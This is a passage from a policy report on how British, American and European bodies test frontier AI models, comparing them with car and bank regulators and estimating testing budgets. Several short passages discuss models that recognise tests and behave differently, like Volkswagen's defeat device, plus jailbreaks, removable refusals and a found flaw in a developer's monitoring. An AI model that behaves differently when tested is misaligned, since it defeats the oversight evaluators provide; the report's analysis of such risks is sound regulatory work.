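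GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though the set-up error helped it, which makes the failure more informative. According to Forkast, OpenAI's own tests had indicated that GPT-5.6 could not attack hardened targets from start to finish without human help. AISI's result is consistent with this, although AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's results for the Astra models also support OpenAI's decision to give them its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Independent testers can be useful even when they confirm the developer's claims, because a minister no longer has to take the company's word for them.

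The test's effect on OpenAI's launch is harder to identify. AISI had the newer model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card on 17 November. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber help and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access. AISI's findings may have contributed, but OpenAI had its own evidence for the Critical rating and could have taken those steps anyway. The effect on public advice is clearer. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI published the result.

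AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far. The result therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI is ahead or whether other developers' models could do the same.

### The American centre's tests

Most of the American centre's evaluations are private. Among those that have become public, the ones the developer had no means of preventing are all of Chinese models:

| Date | Model and developer | How testers could get it | Could the developer have prevented the test? |
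|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | Agreement, jointly with AISI | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI | Agreement, jointly with AISI | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Open weights | No |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Open weights | No |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | Agreement | Yes |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Open weights | No |
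| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Probably a customer account, jointly with AISI | Probably |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown |

The dates refer to the tests or to the documents that reported them. The two joint tests in 2024 took place before the models were released, under that year's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of tests since carried out under the May 2026 agreements is not public.

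The American and British bodies' test of Kimi K3 probably doesn't count as consent-free, although the model's weights are now public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights after the two bodies had published their assessment, so the testers must have reached the model some other way, most likely through the interface Moonshot sells to customers.

The centre's work on GLM-5.2 shows more clearly what testers can do alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's interface. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

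The centre then compared Z.ai's claims with its own results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, the centre measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, the centre's own private test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 achieved 86% of Opus 4.8's score on the public test but only 69% on the private one, where it also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

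Leaked answers could explain the wider gap on the private test, but so could the difference in tasks, since PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language. Either way, the centre could contradict a developer's claim in public because it had its own questions and didn't need the developer's permission.

It also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw. This seems to be because the tasks didn't state a criminal purpose. The centre tested the model with its trained-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. It therefore treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

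Even this test depended partly on developers' consent. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, the centre used versions without the outer safeguards that the public versions have, and it needed the developers' permission to do so. If they had refused, the centre could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have known much less reliably how far the model trailed the best American ones.

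UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different hacking tasks from those the American centre used, and found it comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The American centre also found the model's cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. Agreement between two public bodies using separate tasks is better evidence than either result alone, and open weights make such repeat tests easy to arrange.

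The effects of these assessments are mostly unknown. In the letter, Budd praised the DeepSeek work but did not say how many companies had changed their plans because of it. Z.ai and Moonshot were not required to fix anything, and neither could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Forkast attributes the action against Fable 5 to jailbreak vulnerabilities and reports that the government lifted the controls on 1 July. The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These were among the strongest actions any of the three governments took over a frontier model that year, but Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved.

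Chris Fall, the centre's head at the time, was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and his office seems to have tested the model. But the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Another White House official kept pushing for terms friendlier to the industry. Nobody involved was legally required to consider the centre's findings.

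The centre's absence from the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable is weaker evidence that it lacked influence. Developers had been using its work only months earlier. The contents list of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, includes separate entries for the centre's biology and cyber evaluations. The centre also does some testing in classified settings, so it may have reported flaws that developers couldn't mention in a public card.

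### The AI Office's first four months

The European AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks.

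Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

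Virkkunen didn't name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said others had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

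These are sensible questions, and an answer could reveal an incident that no test would have found. But the office still relies on developers to describe their own models. A company that hasn't noticed an incident can't report it, and the office can't judge from a written answer whether a safeguard works.

No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known as of early December 2026. In November three nonprofits, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal, which suggests they knew of no evaluation already under way. The office also has to consult the AI Board before it starts one, and Uuk mentions no such consultation in a summary of the Board's 18 November meeting. The Commission could still have ordered an evaluation confidentially,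 because it has no duty to announce one.

The office may have tested models by other means. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model during the dispute over Mythos, but what officials did with it is not public. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are not part of the office's record, because ENISA is a separate body and didn't get access to Mythos through an order.

The office has no public record of testing a model yet, and it is unknown whether its information requests have changed any developer's behaviour. But four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests could be preparation for testing.

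### The indicators filled in

The table applies the indicators defined in the previous section. "Unknown" means there is no public figure, so the true value could be good or bad.

| Indicator | AISI | American centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to order access | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Tests completed | More than 30 models by December 2025; total since then unknown | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; total since then unknown | Unknown; no Article 92 evaluation publicly known |
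| Coverage rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consent-free share | Unknown; at least two models tested had open weights | Unknown; at least three tests were of open-weight models | Unknown |
| Access lead | About 7 days for GPT-6.2 Astra; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Depth of access | Unknown; safeguards off for three models on Zero Energy | Unknown; outer safeguards off for three American models | Unknown |
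| Publication rate | Unknown | Unknown, but most evaluations are private | Unknown |
| Publication delay | 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra; otherwise unknown | 9 days for GLM-5.2; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Fix rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Technical vacancy rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The seven-day lead assumes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it published the system card. Each publication delay comes from a single test that the body chose to publish, so neither can be taken as typical.

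The totals for AISI and the American centre shouldn't be compared either, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a model can go through several. A body that tested ten models on hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards could report ten models or 40 evaluations.

No complete value is public for any of the eight measured indicators at any of the three bodies. AISI publishes the most about what it finds in models, but outsiders can't work out what share of important releases it tests or how many of the flaws it reports get fixed. AISI must already have most of that information.

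### Whether influence followed law, skill or closeness to government

AISI's record shows that a testing body can influence developers without any legal power. It finds flaws that developers have missed, and they have a commercial reason to fix them because a widely known jailbreak is bad for business. This influence depends on the testers' skill and on access that developers can withdraw. It is probably weaker when acting on a finding would mean postponing or cancelling a release, and there is no public case of a company doing either because AISI objected.

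AISI seems to have had more effect than the American centre. It has several times the money and staff, which gives it more chances to find something, and it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its findings can reach official advice through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study on using AI to defend public services, cites AISI's evaluations. Legal power can't explain the difference, since neither body has any, and skill alone is a doubtful explanation given the American centre's reputation for technical talent.

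But the British government has not yet faced a decision like the American one on Fable. It has no power to block a model, so AISI's advisers have never had to compete with people trying to protect a company's launch. The White House also interrupted AISI's access in September, despite the institute's standing in London.

The American decisions suggest that testers' closeness to decision-makers matters most when a government is about to use a legal power. The Commerce Department had the authority to restrict Anthropic's models, and its centre had people who could test them. But working inside the department evidently did not bring the testers close enough to shape how it used that authority.

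The export controls used legal power to take a model away from users, which a test report could not have done. In Europe, legal power has so far produced only questions. These cases are too few and too different from one another to measure how much each factor contributed. They suggest that testers' skill is enough to get many flaws repaired without legal power, but that restricting a model requires legal power held by someone willing to listen to the testers.

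The incident questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could be a better test of the European approach. If either company's reply is incomplete, the AI Office will have legal grounds to order an evaluation and will have to decide whether it has the staff to carry one out.

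## How vehicle and bank regulators test without permission

Car and bank regulators have long had the kind of power that the AI Office gained in August 2026. Car regulators mostly take the product away and test it, while bank regulators send their own staff to work inside banks.

### How Volkswagen passed its official tests

From 2008, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide with a defeat device, software that could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory a car runs on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and its speed follows a published pattern. When the software detected signs like these, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back to save fuel, as the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides,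 which harm the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Laboratories could have repeated the official test many times without detecting them. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, had commissioned the researchers to test three diesel cars. They rented or borrowed the cars, so Volkswagen had no chance to prepare them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met it in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment was working.

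The researchers published their results in May 2014, but the public didn't learn the cause for another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software. California's air regulator retested the updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. It then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models, and in August 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception. The researchers had shown that something was wrong, but only a regulator that could block Volkswagen's next models got an explanation. The AI Office has no such routine power over a developer's next model.

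European authorities mostly didn't check the same cars on their own roads. EUobserver's *EU states forsook oversight on car emissions* reports that national authorities neglected to look for cheating software before the scandal broke. Transport & Environment's *‘The US discovering this is really embarrassing’* cites a Financial Times survey of seven national authorities, in which those of Germany, Spain, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had not inspected cars for defeat devices. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says a European Parliament investigation blamed both weak test procedures and poor enforcement.

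A model that recognises a test could avoid detection in the same way if AI testers only reran the developer's published tests. ICCT (2021) notes that car regulators can use tests they haven't specified in advance, such as a different driving pattern or a drive on the road. AI testers can do the same with private tasks.

They could also check their methods as the Joint Research Centre did when it tried its ways of finding defeat devices on cars it already knew had one. An AI testing body could train a model to behave differently whenever it detects a test, then see whether its evaluators notice. If they don't, a clean result on a developer's model is only weak evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

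### The EU's minimum of one test per 40,000 vehicles

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since September 2020, requires each European Union member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. Authorities that carry out more than five tests must devote at least 20% of their required minimum to emissions. A country with 2.8 million registrations must therefore do at least 70 tests, including at least 14 on emissions. A country with 120,000 must do at least five, although the rate alone would require only three.

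National authorities can enter a manufacturer's premises, take samples and demand access to software and algorithms. A country may put the authority that approves cars and the one that later checks them in the same organisation, but it must run them separately. This is useful because officials who approved a car have a reason not to find fault with it.

The Commission must also run its own tests, at its own expense. Manufacturers must supply the production vehicles it selects, at the time and place it chooses, for fair compensation. They must also provide the settings needed to reproduce the approval test. The Commission can hire a laboratory, but not the one that did the original approval test. After testing, the Commission must publish a report that names the manufacturer and describes any breach.

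Two of these car rules are stricter than the EU's rules for AI models. The Commission doesn't have to publish an AI evaluation, and it can hire an evaluator that has worked for the developer. A legislature could copy both car rules almost word for word.

The public evidence on whether member states meet the one-in-40,000 rate is incomplete. Some of it comes from Peter Teffer, a journalist who requested documents on what the states had told the Commission. The Commission first refused to release the states' test plans, saying that this would harm inspections (Teffer, 2021). Teffer replied that manufacturers could hardly redesign cars already on the market to pass, and that the number of planned tests was surely not secret. A second request sought the states' reports on how the rules were working (Teffer, 2026). The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger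 cars* (2024) covers a separate EU rule on testing the emissions of cars already in use.

| Duty | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submit test plans for 2021 | All 27 states, by 1 March 2021 | The Commission had plans from 17 states, and later from 23 |
| Report on how approval and market checks work | All 27 states, by 1 September 2025 | Three states had reported by mid-2026 |
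| Test the emissions of cars in use (separate rule) | A minimum number each year | Germany, Italy and the Netherlands all fell short in 2020–2022 |
| Assess the national approval authorities | The Commission, normally once every five years | None done or planned by mid-2023 |

Neither a plan nor a missing report shows whether a state carried out the tests. The auditors' evidence is stronger because they visited the authorities, though they looked at only three countries during the pandemic. Germany was late because it decided to build and staff its own laboratory. Italy couldn't find a contractor and tested no cars in 2020 or 2021. All three struggled to get used cars with the right mileage and service history.

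An AI regulator that relies on contractors may find, as Italy did, that none is available. A legal minimum for testing is still worth having because it makes a shortfall visible, but only if someone collects and publishes the figures. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so the minimum for AI should depend on the number of releases, not the number of users.

The Commission's own programme has done better. *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe* (Kajander, 2020) describes two new laboratories in Italy for these checks. The auditors found that the Commission had tested 50 vehicles for air pollution by the end of 2021. Britain's vehicle agency, DVSA, tested 25 vehicles, including lorries and buses, in its 2023 emissions programme.

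In 2023 the Commission found no breaches in its standard laboratory and road tests, according to the Joint Research Centre. But in June of that year, ICCT's *Diesel Euro 5 and early Euro 6 cars still show high on-road* (2023) warned all national authorities that older diesels were still emitting large amounts of nitrogen oxides.

New cars may also have become better at passing the new test. In a briefing on the reform, the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise their cars for the official road test and leave emissions high in driving conditions it doesn't cover. It suggested testing cars in those conditions. An AI regulator that announced a fixed test suite would give developers the same opportunity.

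### Buying the product like any other customer

The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys the cars it tests from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't choose or specially prepare them. According to ABC News, the agency puts dummies in the cars, crashes them into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. It gives cars up to five stars for safety, and dealers have to display the ratings on new cars' window stickers. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the safety standards and don't need the agency's approval before sale, so testing purchased cars is an important check on their claims.

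An AI testing body can buy a customer account as anonymously as a vehicle regulator can buy a car, but the developer can close the account mid-test, while a manufacturer can't take back the car. Downloading an open-weight model is closer to buying a car because the developer can't take back the downloaded copy.

Neither method works for an unreleased model, because the regulator cannot buy one. Even the EU's duty to supply cars covers only production vehicles, so it would be a poor guide for a law on models that a company uses internally. Car regulators also have the advantage of a legal limit for nitrogen oxides, so a car either passes or fails. Many AI risks have no agreed limit, so a regulator could measure a model's hacking skill precisely and still have no legal basis for calling it too high.

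### Examiners inside the banks

Bank examiners can see internal information that no customer could buy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, has a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 for many smaller banks. The OCC has long kept resident examiners at the largest banks, where they work all year. A bank that refused them would risk losing the licence it needs to operate. METR's team at Anthropic also works inside the company, but has no legal right to stay.

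The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. Those roughly 110 people outnumber the entire staff of the American AI testing centre, which was probably no more than 83 in July 2026. The comparison is rough because a bank has far more employees and transactions to check than an AI developer, but it suggests that a few dozen people would struggle to work inside every frontier developer.

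Even with 110 people, the regulators missed serious problems at JPMorgan, whose chief investment office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades run from London. The regulators had no examiners in that unit, and Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the unit's results out of some routine reports to the OCC. AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they watched a company's flagship model while a small internal team ran a more dangerous one. A right of access to everything is therefore more useful if the company must also list what it has, including every model it uses internally.

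The OCC gets nearly all its money from fees paid by the banks it supervises, based mainly on their size, so its budget doesn't rely on an annual vote in Congress. A bank can't choose its examiners or withhold the fee because it dislikes their findings. A levy on AI developers could work the same way, and would give a testing body steadier funding than the American centre's $10 million appropriation.

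A regulator funded by a levy can become dependent on a company that pays much of it. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a Senate investigation. The office kept rating the bank as sound through 2007, and the bank failed in September 2008. The fees may not have caused the lenient ratings, but the office had reason to worry about losing the bank, because American banks can change regulators by changing their type of licence. The risk would be greater in AI, where a handful of companies build frontier models. The government could reduce this risk by collecting the levy centrally and setting the testing body's budget separately.

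### Why the public rarely sees the findings

Bank examiners' reports and ratings belong to the regulator, and even the bank may not publish them without permission. The public sees formal enforcement orders, but most problems never lead to one. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors learned this only in April, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own failures.

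Regulators have a good reason for this secrecy. If they announced that a bank was weak, its customers might withdraw their money at once and make it fail, even if it could otherwise have recovered. Examiners also hope that bankers will be more open with them in private.

The first of these reasons barely applies to AI, because a report that a chatbot's safeguards are weak doesn't weaken them further if it omits the method of attack. Governments that copy resident examination from banking should therefore not copy its secrecy. The rules for cars are a better model for publication.

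### Examiners who grow too close to the bank

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and found that they tended to defer to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One supervisor said they had seen examiners captured within three weeks of starting the job, meaning that the examiners had adopted the bank's point of view.

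Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, later made a similar complaint. She lost the job after seven months and sued, alleging that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed the case without a trial. But Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in extracts that journalists released in 2014, supervisors hesitate to challenge the bank.

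These accounts come from one institution, but statistical evidence also suggests that it matters who does the examining. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, differences between the banks are unlikely to explain the gap. The state examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The study found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

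That last finding matters for AI, where critics of evaluators concentrate on jobs and personal ties. American law bars senior bank examiners for one year from taking a job at a bank they oversaw. That rule is sensible, but a similar ban for AI testers wouldn't stop them from going easy on a developer that their own government wants to succeed.

Rotating examiners addresses another part of the problem, since they have less time to adopt the bank's point of view. The OCC has generally moved its lead examiners at large banks after about five years. Rotation means losing some knowledge of the company, which would be a concern for a testing body with only a few experts. But a METR employee found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system in three weeks, so an outsider doesn't always need years inside a company to be useful. A testing body could move its people every year or two and have a second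 team, based in its own offices, review their conclusions.

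## Calculating how much capacity a regulator needs

Published estimates of what a national testing body should cost range from $26 million to $155 million a year. They differ mainly because they cover different work, so a government should check what an estimate includes before adopting it.

### What the published estimates cover

The Institute for Progress estimated the staff, computing and other spending the American centre would need to do the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025. It talked to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at AISI. With $26 million a year, a "limited" centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards. With $84 million, an "equipped" centre could test more often and for more risks, study foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies, and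 play a full part in setting international standards.

About $38 million of the $84 million would go directly to building evaluations, writing standards, monitoring AI and running tests. Another $14 million would pay for bringing in outside expertise, sharing findings, and working with industry and other countries. The remaining $32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, close to the institute's smaller figure, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

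The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a bigger body, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million. The body would do its own safety research as well as testing, and its director could warn the president directly in an emergency.

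Much of the set-up money would presumably pay for a secure computing centre where testers could keep copies of closed models' weights. The federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the building would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. A testing body that examined weights on the developer's own machines could avoid most of this cost.

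Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill that would write the American centre into law, gives a less detailed figure. In July he told a hearing that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill authorises $20 million. In June he proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* quotes him as saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

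His $100 million may also cover more than testing. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised the same sum, and Transformer reports that one section would have had the centre license and oversee private auditors. In June Obernolte also proposed lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew that amendment too. A tight cap could prevent the centre from hiring more testers even if it had the money.

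The two European figures are staff numbers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 in the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Voss pointed out that the Commission had promised 200 people to the team enforcing its law on online platforms. The compliance and safety units had 72 staff between them in July 2026. Both recommended figures include lawyers and compliance officers, so neither is an estimate of how many testers the EU needs.

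The Institute for Progress's rates allow a rough comparison of all these figures. It budgets $350,000 a year for each employee, which is a senior government salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover the agency's other internal costs. It adds 10% for further overhead, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. Each employee adds about $454,000 to the yearly budget.

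| Estimate | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited | About 57 (inferred) | $26 million |
| Institute for Progress, equipped | About 185 (inferred) | $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | 80 to 150 technical staff, plus others | $67 million to $155 million |
| Obernolte | About 220 (inferred) | About $100 million |
| Pour Demain, as cited by Christoph | At least 160 | About $73 million (inferred) |
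| Voss | More than 200 | About $91 million (inferred) |

The inferred European costs are probably too high, since the Commission pays less than the American government would have to. Apart from the one for the limited centre, the estimates are broadly similar in size, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the Institute for Progress and Voss both used AISI as a comparison. If AISI is the wrong size, both could be wrong in the same direction.

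### A worked example

A regulator can't tell from these totals what to do if the number of models doubles, so it needs its own calculation. The example below uses assumed workload figures, which a testing body should replace with figures from its own records.

Suppose a regulator wants to test 24 releases a year. That is a faster pace than AISI's, which tested more than 30 models in its first two years. The regulator tests each model in five risk areas, such as hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Each area takes six person-weeks, which covers setting up the model, running the tests, marking the answers, reading the transcripts and writing the report. An employee works 42 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training.

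Testing the releases then takes 24 × 5 × 6 = 720 person-weeks, or about 17 person-years. The regulator also employs 30 people to build and repair test suites, and another 10 to attack safeguards, retest fixes and investigate incidents. It has one support post for every six technical staff, the most generous ratio in the range the Institute for Progress used.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
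| Testing releases | 720 ÷ 42 | 17.1 people |
| Building test suites | Assumed | 30 people |
| Safeguards and incidents | Assumed | 10 people |
| Support | 57.1 ÷ 6 | 9.5 people |
| **All staff** | | **66.7 people** |
| Staff costs | 66.7 × $350,000 | $23.3 million |
| Overhead | 10% of staff costs | $2.3 million |
| Contracts | 10% of $25.7 million | $2.6 million |
| Computing | 8% of $25.7 million | $2.1 million |
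| **Total** | | **$30.3 million** |

By this calculation, a regulator needs about 67 people and $30 million a year. This excludes long-term research, a secure computing centre and lawyers to enforce access orders. Spreading the federation's set-up cost over ten years would add $15.5 million to $27.5 million a year, so a regulator that wanted to hold model weights itself might need $46 million to $58 million a year.

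Two comparisons suggest that the example is at least reasonable. It has 1.75 suite builders for every release tester, which is similar to the split in the Institute for Progress's larger budget, where $1.80 goes to developing evaluations and standards for every dollar spent on monitoring and running tests. AISI spends about $343,000 per staff member in total, including research grants. At that rate 67 people would cost $23 million, so the American rates may be somewhat high for a British regulator.

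### How the total changes

| Change to the example | Effect on yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 48 releases instead of 24 | +$9.1 million |
| 12 releases instead of 24 | −$4.5 million |
| A sixth risk area, with six more suite builders | +$5.0 million |
| Twice as many suite builders | +$15.9 million |
| Ten times as much computing | +$18.5 million |

Only about 30% of the budget depends on the number of releases. The average cost is $1.26 million per release, but testing one more adds only about $380,000, because the tests and most of the staff are already in place. A government therefore can't save much by testing fewer models. It also shouldn't fund a testing body with a fee per test, because in a year with few releases the body would struggle to pay the people who build its tests.

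The number of suite builders matters more than the number of releases, and how many are needed depends on how long a suite lasts. The Institute for Progress assumed that evaluations could run "for many years before needing major updates", which would let the centre move its engineers to other work after the first few years. If half of the 30 builders could do so, the example would cost $8 million less. But AISI's Zero Energy network was too easy for the best models from the start. Suites in some slower-moving areas may last for years, but a regulator that tests hacking should plan to keep its builders.

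The effect of extra computing is harder to judge. In the example, the regulator has $2.1 million for 120 assessments (24 releases in five areas), or about $17,000 each. At $168 a run, that would pay for more than eight tests of 12 runs each, the number AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The regulator would also need spare computing for trial runs and for hosting open-weight models, but $17,000 looks like enough for most hacking tests at current prices.

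This amount of computing might not remain enough, because newer models tend to need larger token budgets to show their full ability. Ten times the computing would bring the total to about $49 million and raise computing's share of the budget from 7% to 42%. The percentage method would also make a regulator with lower salaries appear to need fewer tokens, so it's better to multiply the number of runs by the price of each one.

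The example probably budgets too little for human comparison groups. Timing skilled people on one set of 50 long tasks could cost $1 million, according to the LessWrong estimate, so the $2.6 million for contracts would cover only two sets. A new set for each of the five areas could cost $5 million a year, almost twice the contract budget. Uplift trials with novices would cost extra.

Yearly totals also don't show how unevenly the work arrives. One release takes 30 person-weeks to test. If the developer gives access two weeks before launch, 15 people must work on it at once, which 17 testers can only just manage. If it gives one week, as OpenAI seems to have done for GPT-6.2 Astra, the regulator needs 30 people. If releases came at random, two or more would arrive in the same fortnight about six times a year. The suite builders could help if they knew the tests well enough, but they would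 fall behind with their own work. A regulator that expects short notice therefore needs either more people than it would if the work were spread evenly or a legal right to earlier access.

By the same calculation, the $20 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for about 44 people, about 38 of them technical. If 17 tested releases and ten worked on safeguards and incidents, about 11 would be left to build test suites, rather than 30. The centre could keep testing every model for a while, but it couldn't replace its test suites quickly enough.

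### Simpler ways to set a budget

Some governments may prefer to spend the same share of their budget as another country does. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its centre got the same share of the government budget as AISI gets in Britain. That figure depends heavily on what counts as the budget. Measured against total British public spending of about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending of about $7 trillion, AISI's £66 million corresponds to only about $355 million. The Institute for Progress therefore probably used a narrower measure of British spending.

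Even $355 million is nearly 12 times the cost of the worked example. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so there is little reason for the budget to grow with government spending. The rule also gives small countries too little. A state with a tenth of Britain's public spending would get about $8.6 million, enough for 19 people, although it would have the same models to test.

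A small state would do better to share the work. Two countries that split the 30 suite builders equally would each save about $8 million a year. The European Commission expects a similar saving from its plan to supervise some AI systems centrally, according to the Council of the EU. The Commission would need 53 extra posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff, while national authorities would need 117 to do the same work. Those posts are for supervising AI systems, not testing models, but both arrangements save staff by avoiding duplicate work. Each partner should keep its own copy of any shared suite in case the other withdraws.

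A fixed test rate, like the EU's minimum for cars, would tie the budget to the number of models. If a law required the regulator to test half of all relevant releases, the budget in the worked example would fall by only $4.5 million, or 15%. An underfunded regulator could also meet the target with shallow tests. The rate is more useful as a legal minimum than as a way to calculate a budget, especially if the regulator tests every model in the most capable class and picks others at random, so that developers can't predict its choices.

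The third option is to set the testing body's budget as a share of what developers spend. Suppose frontier developers together spend $50 billion a year on research and training, and the law gives the testing body 0.1% of that, or $50 million. The budget would rise when companies built larger models, which might well need longer tests. But if their spending doubled because chips became more expensive, the testing body would get another $50 million for the same work. If an investment slump halved their spending, the testing body would lose $25 million while all the existing models stayed in use. Developers would also argue about which costs count. A levy based on spending could be a good way to raise the money, but the workload should determine how much to raise.

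### Whether money helps without authority

Transformer argues that more funding, even at AISI's level, might not give the American centre the authority to do its job. Its strongest evidence is that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Another $70 million would not have required the president's advisers to read the test results. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expects that $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

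The worked example shows how much money a regulator can waste if it lacks the authority to require access. Suppose that 18 of the 24 releases are closed models and every developer refuses access. The regulator can still test the six open-weight models. Laying off the testers it no longer needs would cut its costs to about $23.5 million, but each tested model would then cost $3.9 million instead of $1.26 million. The regulator would also learn nothing about the closed models before launch.

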